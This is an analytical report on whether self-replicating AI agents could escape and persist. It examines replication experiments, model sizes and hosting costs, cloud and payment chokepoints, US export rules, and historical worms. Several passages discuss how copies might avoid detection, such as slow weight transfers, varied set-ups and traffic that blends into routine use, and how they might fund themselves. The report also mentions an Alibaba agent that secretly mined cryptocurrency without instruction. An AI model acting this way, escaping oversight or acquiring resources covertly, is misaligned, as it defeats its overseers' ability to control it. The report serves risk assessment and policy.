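| Keep finding targets as other copies use them up | Each agent had one target reserved for it |

Other experiments partly fill some of these gaps. Guan and colleagues' worm scanned for its own targets, though inside an isolated network. RepliBench includes tasks on keeping access to a machine, on which 2025 models did poorly. But no published experiment has combined all the steps of replication while people tried to stop it.

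The experiments measured how fast copies multiply on easy targets but not how long they last, which may be the most important omission. Suppose a copy on the open internet makes a new one every two days. If copies last one day on average, the reproduction number is 0.5 and the population dies out, but if they last ten days, it is 5 and the population grows. No laboratory result so far helps much in determining which case is more realistic.

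Sceptics can reasonably say that every step missing from a laboratory demonstration makes success on the open internet less likely, though how much less depends on the model. The attack on Hugging Face showed that real defences do not always stop leading models. Those models were private and hundreds of agents worked together, so their success gives little reason to think that a single copy of Qwen3.6-27B could do the same. But it makes it risky to treat the defences left out of laboratory tests as a permanent barrier.

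### Whether defenders would notice

Air and colleagues accept that a self-replicating agent leaves signs, such as large file transfers, busy accelerators, new model servers and network scans, but they give four reasons why defenders might still miss it. Agents in the experiments transferred the weights in several ways, and some downloaded them from Hugging Face instead. They also set up each copy differently, so defenders would have no fixed pattern to look for. Large transfers and model servers are routine in companies that work with AI. Finally, new copies appear in much less than the ten days that a typical company takes to detect an intruder.

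The experiments did not test any of this, because nobody was monitoring the targets. The point about routine traffic is probably the best of the four, since most machines with suitable accelerators are in places where people move and run models all day. Varied set-ups would defeat software that searches for known files, but would not hide a busy accelerator from an owner who wanted to use it.

The ten-day figure is a median for intrusions of all kinds, many of which are far less conspicuous than running a large model, so an owner might discover a copy much sooner. But half of those intrusions lasted longer than ten days, and a spreading population of copies would survive best among the least attentive owners. A defence that works at a typical company may therefore do little to stop the spread elsewhere.

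### Tests since May 2026

The main later test is Anthropic's October study of cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that small models could pass tests of individual steps without being able to complete the whole sequence. The same gap made the RepliBench scores hard to interpret.

In simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to do so. GLM-5.2 is larger than the models Zhou and Freeman have in mind for household devices. They estimate that small models will match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small models carrying their own weights from device to device may be possible soon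 after. Zhou and Freeman are extrapolating from test scores, and nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of replicator.

The researchers again made the break-in very easy. According to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, the complete runs took place on emulated Android devices with a debugging connection that required no authentication. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not publicly shown a replicator spreading between real consumer devices in normal use.

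The study is more informative about installation. A 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Centrum.cz reports that the model's success rate at this step rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when it passed notes from one generation to the next. So copies could get better at installing themselves without any change to their weights. The chain calculation for Qwen doesn't account for this, and might understate how likely later copies are to succeed if they inherit useful notes.

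But installation took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and a larger one 71 to 150 hours, compared with less than an hour for a complete replication in the Palisade experiments. Each generation would take days, which gives owners and internet providers more time to react if they notice anything.

Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* points out that Anthropic's experiments do not show that autonomous replication is happening in the real world. By mid-October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case outside the laboratory. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a few copies on neglected servers could easily escape notice. It is better evidence against rapid, large-scale spread, which would be hard to miss.

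Palisade published its code and prompts in May, so a competent person could have tried to release a replicating agent at any time since. If the laboratory rates held on the open internet, one release could have produced a visible outbreak within days. Either nobody has made a serious attempt, or the steps missing from the experiments are hard enough to have stopped one, and the public record does not make clear which.

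## File size and the cost of running a copy

The missing steps may be hard partly because capable language models are so large. They take up tens to thousands of gigabytes, whereas many computer worms are smaller than a photograph. Simple arithmetic settles much of the question about size, but there is little evidence about whether copies could earn enough to pay for the chips they run on.

### How large the file is

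A model's file consists almost entirely of its weights, so its size follows from how many there are and how precisely the file stores each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often release a model's weights at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the file but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits but only 13.5 GB at 4. The largest open-weight models are far bigger. In *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports that its model of the same name has 2.8 trillion parameters with 4-bit weights, which comes to about 1.4 TB.

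| Model | Bits per parameter | File size | Transfer at 1 Gbit/s | Transfer at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 4 | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters | 16 | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B, as copied in the Palisade experiments | about 8 | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters | 8 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
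| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, so it should be 550 GB at 4 bits per parameter. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the actual size as 626 GB, 14% more. Files of this kind also hold scaling factors and usually keep some weights at higher precision. A user's post on Moonshot AI's download page similarly puts the real Kimi K3 file at about 1.56 TB.

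### Moving the file

The transfer times in the table assume that the connection runs at full speed, but the slower end limits the actual speed. Even so, 16 minutes for 119 GB is not much of an obstacle, since it fits within the 30 to 60 minutes that a whole replication took in the Palisade experiments. A home connection that uploads at 20 Mbit/s would need about 13 hours, but an agent using an open-weight model can avoid the upload by having the new machine download the weights from a public site.

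Large transfers sometimes fail. Across the three hops that Air and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-122B got its weights onto the target in 47 of the 85 runs in which it had found the files (55%). Qwen3.6-27B, whose file is at most about half the size, succeeded in 27 of 27. But size can't be the whole explanation, and a better agent seems to overcome the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 moved the same 119 GB as Qwen3.5-122B in 35 of 35 runs, while Qwen3.6-35B failed with its smaller file in three of seven.

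Detection is a more serious difficulty, except at companies that move models around every day. An agent could try to avoid it by sending the file slowly. At 10 Mbit/s, 1% of a gigabit connection, 119 GB takes about 26 hours. A copy that survived for ten days could then complete about nine transfers one after another, compared with 240 at one an hour. Sending the file slowly would therefore greatly slow an outbreak but might not stop it.

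Storage also limits the choice of targets. Most servers with accelerators have room for 119 GB, but 1.56 TB would fill or overflow many ordinary disks, and an owner is likely to investigate a disk that suddenly fills up. File size mainly adds to the risk of discovery for the models that have copied themselves in experiments, but it rules out most machines for the strongest open-weight models, whose memory requirements rule out even more.

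### Why a copy needs fast memory

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, the machine has to read every weight that the model uses for it. The speed of memory therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the weights read per token

An A100 accelerator reads its memory at roughly 2,000 GB a second. A 27-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits could therefore produce at most about 37 tokens a second on it. The main memory of a typical desktop computer delivers perhaps 80 GB a second, which allows about 1.5 tokens a second, or 6 if the weights are at 4 bits. If the weights don't fit in memory and the machine has to read them from a fast disk at 5 GB a second, each token takes about 11 seconds at 16 bits.

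An agent also has to read the results of its commands, and the processor's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do this. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. A 27-billion-parameter model would take about 45 minutes to read 50,000 tokens of command output on a desktop processor that does a trillion operations a second, and around ten seconds on an A100 at its peak rate. An ordinary processor can run the model, but a job that takes an hour on an accelerator could take days. A copy running on an ordinary processor would therefore have time for fewer attempts at making a successor before someone removes it.

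Some newer designs, called mixture-of-experts models, read less data per token because they divide most of their weights into blocks and use only a few for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 blocks at a time, or 104 billion parameters in all, so it reads about 52 GB per token instead of 1.4 TB. But the choice of blocks changes from token to token, so the whole model still has to be in fast memory.

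The design makes a bigger difference for small models. Qwen3.6-35B, one of the models that copied itself in the Palisade experiments, uses about 3 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits per parameter, it would read 1.5 GB per token and could in principle produce about 50 tokens a second from a desktop's main memory. Its file would be about 17.5 GB, which fits on a computer with 32 GB of memory. The claim that copies need accelerators is therefore strong for large models but much weaker for this one, although reading long outputs would still be slow.

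A machine also needs spare memory for the text that the model is working on. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from a benchmarking project at the Belgian research institute imec, found that Kimi K3 did not fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators and 1.5 TB of accelerator memory, because the weights left no room for that text. The testers had to use eight B300s, which had 2.3 TB and raised the hardware cost by about 20%. Few of the machines that an escaped copy might find would have enough memory.

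### What a copy would pay in rent

Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1–2 an hour, or about $730–1,460 a month. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, which together rent for $5–8 an hour, or about $3,650–5,840 a month. These prices look realistic. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists one marketplace's prices on 8 October 2026 as $1.35 an hour for an A100 and $2.73 for an H100. At those rates, the smaller model would cost about $990 a month to run and the larger about $3,990.

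Stronger models cost many times more. According to Gupta, in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, the guides to running Ergo start at a server with eight H200 or B200 accelerators, which costs $400,000–500,000 to buy. At the $3.62 an hour that Mills lists for an H200, renting eight would cost about $21,000 a month. (Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives a lower minimum of four accelerators, but of the newer and larger GB300 type.)

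The cheaper models also perform worse. On 64 real coding tasks, aistack found that a model small enough for a single accelerator solved about a third, while the leading commercial model solved 40 of them. Kimi K3 later solved 86%, although the tasks may have been in its training data. A copy with low rent therefore has low earning power, and better prospects come with a much higher rent.

Running one copy alone is inefficient as well. A company with many customers can advance many replies at once each time it reads the weights. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) estimates that running open-weight models on rented accelerators costs $0.12–0.35 per million output tokens when the hardware is fully busy. A lone copy producing 37 tokens a second on an A100 rented at $1.35 an hour would cost about $10 per million. The comparison is loose because Ornn's estimate covers other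 models and hardware, but the gap is large. The copy could narrow it by running many tasks in parallel from one set of weights, if it could find enough work.

Even businesses struggle to run their own models cheaply. Downing (2026), in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*, describes a firm that paid $13,200 a month to rent four accelerators, double its bill for Claude. The firm still could not beat the price that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, charges for access to its model. Gupta reports a test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice as much as using Amazon's hosted version.

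For a copy that has to cover its own costs, the cheapest way to keep running is to buy access to a hosted model, but then the company that hosts the model can cut it off. Carrying its own weights makes the copy harder to stop but more expensive to run.

### When a copy can pay for itself

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an AI agent would need to survive without a human sponsor. Its expected income must at least cover its running cost, which includes inference, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Server rent is therefore only the minimum it would have to earn. An agent with no savings could earn enough on average and still be unable to pay a bill after a bad month.

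Growth is harder than survival, because the surplus has to pay for new copies. Let *E* be a copy's monthly income, *C* its monthly running cost, *S* the cost of setting up a successor and *L* the number of months a copy lasts on average. If it spends its whole surplus on successors, the reproduction number is

*R* = (*E* − *C*) × *L* ÷ *S*

and the population grows only if *E* is greater than *C* + *S*/*L*. Suppose that a copy pays $1,000 a month to run, needs another $1,000 to start a successor (say, a month's rent in advance) and lasts two months. It survives on $1,000 a month but has to earn more than $1,500 for the population to grow. If defenders cut its average life to two weeks, the figure rises to about $3,000. Better detection and higher costs therefore reinforce each other.

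Qu and colleagues point out that an agent does not need to earn money all the time. A copy could rent an accelerator only when it had paid work, and wait on a cheap server in between. Surviving this way is much easier than paying for an accelerator every month. A waiting copy does little harm, but it could be hard to find.

Copies also don't need to earn their running costs if someone else pays. At the marketplace price, a person with $100,000 could keep about a hundred copies of Qwen3.6-27B running for a month. That might be enough for a criminal campaign or a reckless experiment, though the copies would stop when the money ran out unless they had found another source of funds.

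### What agents have earned

The best evidence on earnings, from 2025, suggests that an AI agent would struggle to fund itself. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on complete freelance projects such as 3D modelling and architectural design. The agent Manus succeeded on 2.5% of them. If each project paid $200 (an invented figure), an agent with this success rate would earn an average of $5 per attempt and need about 200 attempts a month to rent one A100. It might have enough computing time for that many attempts, but it would also need clients willing to hire it despite its failure rate.

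That result probably understates what the best agents could earn now, because models have improved much since and because it covers difficult and varied projects, whereas an agent could specialise. In another case that Qu and colleagues describe, a developer reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate it would make about $870 a month, enough to rent an A100 at the bottom of the price range but not at $1.35 an hour. This figure rests on one person's account of one week, and a thousand copies posting to the same sites would presumably each earn much less.

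Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, received a larger windfall. Qu and colleagues cite a BBC article whose title calls it a crypto millionaire. A million dollars would rent an A100 for more than 80 years. But most agents of this kind depend on issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, which exposes them to changes in platform rules. Later copies would also find it hard to repeat a fortune that came from being a curiosity.

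None of these cases shows an agent covering its costs for months without help. Qu and colleagues say the field lacks a comprehensive test that measures income and running costs together, so nobody can say with much confidence how far current agents are from breaking even.

### Competing with richer users of better models

Sceptics add that a rogue copy would have to compete for hardware as well as for work. Companies, governments and criminal groups want the same accelerators, and many of them have more money and better models. A model at the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, could probably have made its owner rich in 2011, when nobody else had anything similar. A business built on it today would lose its customers to firms using newer models. On this argument, a copy's earnings depend on how capable it is compared with its rivals, which keep improving as AI advances.

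Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo, an open-weight model, solved 65% of a set of internal software tasks at an average cost of $1.41 per task, or about $2.16 for each one solved. An agent that could charge $20 for such work would make a large profit, but its customers could instead buy access to Ergo directly or use Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 85%. On Amazon's longest tasks, Ergo was the best of the open-weight models with 20.5%, while the closed model Fable 5.2 reached 72.6%. The gap between open-weight and closed models is not always so wide. On AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test of professional work, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 73.3, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 69.5 and slightly behind Fable 5.2 at 76.4.

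Critics reply that it is unwise to assume models will stay expensive to run. Future models may cost far less and still have the skills needed to escape and earn money, and they may also design effective malware to help them. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that falling costs make more kinds of work profitable. They accept that economic difficulty may delay self-funding agents but deny that it rules them out.

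If computing costs halve for everyone, competition should push down the price of ordinary online work as well. When *E*, *C* and *S* in the growth formula all halve, *R* stays the same. General progress in efficiency therefore does little for a copy that sells lawful services, which supports the sceptics on this point.

Cheaper computing helps a copy much more if its income doesn't depend on the price of computing. Suppose the copy in the earlier example takes $1,500 a month from fraud victims, which gives it an *R* of 1. If its running and set-up costs fall to $500 each and its income doesn't change, *R* rises to 4. Other criminals would compete for the same victims, so its income might fall too, but probably not in proportion to the price of an accelerator. A fixed budget from a human sponsor would also buy more computing. A copy that steals its computing power avoids most of the rent.

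## Whether cloud providers and payment firms can cut a copy off

A copy that rents a machine needs an account with a cloud provider, a means of payment that the provider accepts, and a host that keeps the machine running. The cloud provider, the payment firm and the host can each ask who the customer is, refuse the business or end it later, without first having to search the internet for the copy.

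Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, make a general version of this argument. An AI agent acts mostly through APIs, the interfaces through which one company's software accepts requests from another's. The company that runs the interface decides which requests to accept. They think this arguably restrains a misbehaving AI agent more strongly than the law restrains a human one. However, their article is mainly about agents that work for a known user, and an escaped copy may not have one.

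### One rental, from sign-up to shutdown

Practice differs between providers, but a typical rental gives the provider several chances to notice something.

| Stage | What the provider can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Name, contact details, network address, any identity documents | Refuse, or ask for more proof |
| Adding a means of payment | Whether the payment works and, for a card, whose name is on it | Refuse, or demand a deposit |
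| Requesting accelerators | How many, of what type and in which region | Set a limit, or have staff review the request |
| Running the model | How busy the chips are, and how much data goes where | Investigate, or suspend the machine |
| Attacking other machines | Unusual outgoing connections, complaints from victims | Cut off network access |
| Paying the next bill | Late, failed or disputed payments | Stop the machine |
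| Shutdown | The contents of the disk, if the law and the contract allow | Keep evidence, look for related accounts |

Cloud providers know much more about who their customers are than about what those customers are doing. Running a language model all day is a normal use of a rented accelerator, and many customers would object if staff looked inside their machines. A copy that pays on time and attacks nobody might therefore go unnoticed between sign-up and shutdown. One that scans the internet for victims is much easier to catch, because the victims complain.

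An identity check also establishes only who is renting the machine. If the person who releases a copy rents its first machine, that person will pass the check as a genuine customer. The check may still be useful, since investigators will then know whom to question.

A copy that buys access to a hosted model is more exposed than one that rents a bare machine. The company that runs the model receives every prompt and produces every reply, so it can look for signs of an agent acting alone. The OpenClaw personas that spread as small text files rely on hosted models in this way.

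### What the law asks of cloud companies

The main US attempt to make cloud companies identify their customers is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. It would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The bureau, acting on a January 2021 executive order, asked the public about minimum standards for these checks and about the records companies should keep. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supports the aim but argues that flaws in the proposed measures would make them ineffective.

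Comments on the Department of Commerce (2024) proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and it seems to have gone no further. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy, lists it as not enacted, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final rule. Even in force, the duty to verify would have covered only foreign customers, so a copy running on an American's account would have been largely outside it.

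The American rules that did take effect in 2026 concern chip exports to China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to use rigorous "Know Your Customer" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

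A broader rule then took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop anyone from evading existing chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries.

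"Significant" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chips' computing capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 accelerators. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, so about 375 copies of it could run within the limit. Even above that limit, the rule would apply only if the customer was a company from one of the listed countries.

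The rule may still make it harder to rent out accelerators without checking who the customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the restricted countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rule presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre will not provide the information. A provider that prefers not to know its customers could then have trouble buying the chips a copy would try to rent.

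It is unclear how long this pressure will last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes a bill that would give the bureau clear authority over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Without this law, the rule looks open to challenge in court.

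Other governments have taken smaller steps. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials would then know where the GPUs are, which would help if they ever had to look for copies, but not who is using them. None of these measures requires a provider to check whether a customer's software is acting on its own.

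### Whether a provider must act on a warning

*How do you shut down an escaped model?* describes a hypothetical call to Amazon's cloud division to report a rogue AI on its servers. The writer wonders whether the staff would respond sensibly, and what they could do if the account holder was cooperating with the AI.

Cloud companies generally reserve the right in their contracts to suspend customers who fail to pay, attack others or give false details. An AI system is not a legal person, so its account must either belong to a real person or company or use false details. If the details are false, the provider can close the account on that ground alone. If the account belongs to a real customer who pays the bills and harms nobody, the provider can probably still end the contract but has much less reason to.

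Of these American measures, the 2021 executive order comes closest to giving providers a duty, and not only a right, to disconnect a customer. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* explains that the Commerce Secretary may require American providers to block or limit accounts used by particular foreign malicious cyber actors. The Secretary must first find that a foreign country has many such actors using American services, or that a foreign person has a pattern of offering those services for malicious use. A single runaway program of unknown origin fits neither description well. The procedures for using this power were also part of the unfinished 2024 proposal.

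Congress has so far considered allowing cloud companies to report suspected misuse, but not requiring them to. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026, which would allow voluntary reports to the Commerce Department. One sponsor said the bill would give companies the "legal clarity" to report, which suggests that some now hesitate.

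An American provider warned about a rogue system may act, but these measures don't require it to unless an official or a court orders it. European Union law is somewhat stricter. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, a hosting company can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal activity on its servers and fails to act promptly. The company therefore has a strong reason to act against a copy that is stealing or hacking, but much less reason to act against one that is running without doing anything illegal.

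Most providers would probably disconnect a copy once they were convinced it was attacking people, since complaints are bad for business, but convincing them could take time. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received an alert about their own agents and let the test continue. A cloud company would know far less about a stranger's machine.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to an identified person or organisation, with a way to revoke the agent's authority. An escaped copy would be unlikely to register, and the paper lists participants outside the system as a limitation. But if most legitimate agents were registered, a provider could treat an unregistered one as suspicious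 without having to prove that it had done anything wrong.

### Paying without a bank

Ordinary payments give the authorities another point of control. Marino and Juels (2025) note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that money normally moves through banks, which must identify their customers and can halt payments or freeze accounts. Cryptocurrency has no such intermediary by design. Any person or program that holds the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it, and generally no central authority can stop or reverse a transaction.

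Some companies still have some control over cryptocurrency. Exchanges that swap it for ordinary money, and companies that look after other people's keys, often have to identify their customers. The issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can block particular addresses and freeze or confiscate the funds in them. Marino and Juels think these controls are limited, since stablecoins remain popular with money launderers.

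Several products now make it much simpler for agents to pay automatically. AgentKit, from the exchange Coinbase, gives an agent tools for managing a wallet. The x402 standard lets a website charge an agent in stablecoins, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced with a group of payment companies, covers stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies as well as conventional payments. But a stablecoin's issuer can freeze it, so an agent that pays in stablecoins still depends on a firm that could cut it off.

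Irreversible payments can also hurt the agent. Marino and Juels describe an agent that meant to give someone $100 worth of a cryptocurrency but sent $450,000 worth, and another that an attacker tricked into sending $100,000. A bank might have recovered some of that money. One such mistake could leave a copy with a month's rent in its wallet unable to pay for its servers.

Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. This is some evidence that an agent may seek money on its own initiative, though in this case the people who ran the machines noticed.

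An AI copy that rents a machine with cryptocurrency avoids the bank, but the cloud company can still shut the machine down.

### What *Self-Sovereign Agent* shows and what it supposes

Qu and colleagues make the fullest case that an agent could get past all these firms. They argue that the necessary mechanisms already exist, but they did not build or test such an agent. Their paper combines products and reported cases into a possible design, and some parts of the design are much better supported than others.

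| What the agent must do | What already exists | What the paper supposes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold money | Wallets that a program can control | Very little |
| Buy access to a model | Services such as OpenRouter that take cryptocurrency | That they go on serving an agent with no human sponsor |
| Rent machines | Some newer cloud services that take cryptocurrency | That the agent can set up and keep enough suitable machines |
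| Pay unaided | x402 and AP2 | That sellers accept payments no person has approved |
| Cover its costs | A few windfalls and short-lived successes | A steady profit, at least in some narrow line of work |
| Outlast removal | No measured case | That new instances appear faster than hosts remove old ones |

The paper supports the sceptics on one important point. Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence, and an agent at the second level earns its own living but is still tied to a particular host or to an account that requires identification. Shutting down that one instance can disable the agent however much money it has. To reach the third level, it must replace instances faster than others take them down:

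λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

This is equivalent to a reproduction number above one. The paper gives no figures for either rate, so it states the condition an agent would need to meet but doesn't show that any agent could meet it.

Qu and colleagues also consider who would hold the money. Each copy might have its own wallet, all the copies might share one with the developer, or each might keep a private wallet and pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the first agents to use one of the arrangements that pay the developer, because people build these agents for profit. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the copies from operating or reproducing by withdrawing the money. So the earliest self-funding agents may well have an owner the police could find.

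Suggestions for governments include watching for unusual patterns of automated renting, making fully automated participation more costly, and freezing an agent's funds. All of these rely on the firms a copy has to deal with.

### One lax provider

Cutting off a copy requires every provider to keep refusing it. Suppose there are a hundred providers and each has a 1% chance of accepting a copy. If those chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will accept it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising standards at the largest companies does little to reduce this risk, because the copy will end up with the least careful provider.

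A provider that accepts one copy may not have room for many. Each copy of Qwen3.6-27B needs one suitable accelerator, so a provider with 200 of them can host at most 200 copies, and only by turning away all other customers. Accelerators are expensive, and the firms with the most of them tend to have large customers, security staff and reputations to protect. Smaller and less careful firms probably have fewer, though nobody seems to have measured this.

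A provider also doesn't need perfect checks at sign-up if it monitors accounts reasonably well afterwards, because a copy has to escape notice every day and pay every bill. Take the earlier example of a copy that costs $1,000 to set up and $1,000 a month to run, and add some invented detection rates. If the host has a 2% chance each day of detecting and removing the copy, it lasts 50 days on average and must earn more than $1,600 a month for the population to grow. If the daily chance is 20%, the copy lasts five days on average and must earn more than $7,000 a month.

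Qu and colleagues reply that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread itself across providers and countries. They are probably right, and most sceptics could agree, but prevalence matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. A few dozen copies at a careless host might be a lasting nuisance, but they would be too few for most of the more alarming scenarios. Qu and colleagues answer that even rare agents could matter out of proportion to their number, as early malware and botnets did. That is possible, but those botnets grew by taking over other people's machines rather than renting them.

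Cloud providers and payment firms can cut off only their customers, so they can do much less about copies on machines taken over without payment. Anthropic warned in October that replicating models on household devices would have no central switch-off point, The Straits Times reported. Anthropic's own test still had such a point, however. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat*, GLM-5.2 directed the spread from a separate server because the target machines could not run it, and it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them. No other open-weight model tested could take over GLM-5.2's role, so whoever ran that server could have stopped the spread by switching it off.

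## What self-spreading malware shows

Computer worms are malware that copies itself from one machine to another without help, using other people's machines without paying for them. Air and colleagues call such malware routine. Worms are the closest precedent for self-replicating AI. Sceptics can point out that self-copying code has existed for decades without ending civilisation. Their opponents can answer that some of it did billions of dollars of damage and that some of the rest was never fully eradicated.

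### Four outbreaks

The first worm to attract wide attention appeared on 2 November 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written it to exploit two software flaws and weak passwords. According to GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, it had reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 or so computers within hours. (The 6,000 was largely a guess, and one systems administrator who surveyed the network counted about 2,000.)

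Morris said he had not meant to do any damage. But he had programmed the worm to install another copy one time in seven when it reached a machine that already had it, and the extra copies slowed computers until they were useless. Some regional networks disconnected for days to avoid reinfection. University experts led the removal, which took two days at most sites, and fixing the flaws the worm used stopped it from spreading. The main losses were staff time and computing time. However, GAO thought that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage.

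Conficker, which appeared in late 2008, infected millions of Windows machines. The infected machines checked a long and changing list of web addresses for instructions, so companies that normally competed formed a working group to register the addresses first. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) explains that by early February 2009 the group was registering as many of them as it could and directing the infected machines to its own servers. ICANN (2010), which coordinates the internet's address system, describes nearly a year of containment.

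The Conficker Working Group largely kept the worm's author from using the infected machines, although some downloaded a spam program or fake antivirus software. The group considered its inability to clean the infected machines its biggest failure, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reported that millions of machines still carried the worm two years after the outbreak.

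In May 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, as Guan and colleagues recall in their paper on AI worms. The worm used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It checked whether a certain web address existed and stopped if it did. A security researcher noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it on the day of the outbreak, which halted most of the spread. Altered versions kept circulating, and in August 2018 one of them stopped production at factories belonging to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

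NotPetya followed in June 2017, using stolen passwords and the same flaw. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The worm entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their tax software, spread to multinational firms, and caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. Nobody found a switch that stopped it everywhere, but it spread mainly inside networks it had already entered, so it ran out of machines to infect. Its victims had to rebuild their systems. The flaw remained after NotPetya had mostly disappeared, and Guan and colleagues included it in their 2026 test network as an example of a real weakness.

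### Spread and damage

Conficker infected far more machines than NotPetya but did much less harm, mainly because NotPetya made data unrecoverable while Conficker mostly waited for commands. A worm's ability to spread has therefore been a poor guide to the damage it does, which fits the sceptics' view that self-replication is a poor marker of catastrophic risk.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence than it looks. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its chance per trial could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. A hundred major worms without a catastrophe would therefore be compatible with a risk of up to 3% from each. The lack of a catastrophe is also partly due to the choices of the people who wrote the worms. Morris did not try to destroy anything, and some investigators suspected that Conficker's author had never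 intended to use the machines it infected.

Two of the four worms probably went well beyond what their makers wanted. Morris misjudged how fast his program would copy itself, and NotPetya, a weapon apparently aimed at Ukraine, shut down companies around the world. This supports the worry that someone who releases a self-replicating AI system for a limited purpose could lose control of it.

Conficker is also a real example of what Segerie predicted for AI, a population that persists like an endemic virus despite serious efforts to remove it. But Conficker did very little on the machines it infected, so their owners had little reason to look for it. The Morris worm used so much computing power that many sites had reported it within an hour. A working copy of a language model would be more like the Morris worm in this respect, because it needs a great deal of computing power whenever it does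 anything.

### What an outbreak needs

The reproduction number of a worm is the product of four factors:

*R* = attempts per day × share of suitable targets × success rate × days before removal

A target is suitable if a copy can reach it and exploit a weakness in it, and if it can host another copy. In 1988, the last condition already limited the Morris worm, whose main part could run on only two families of computer.

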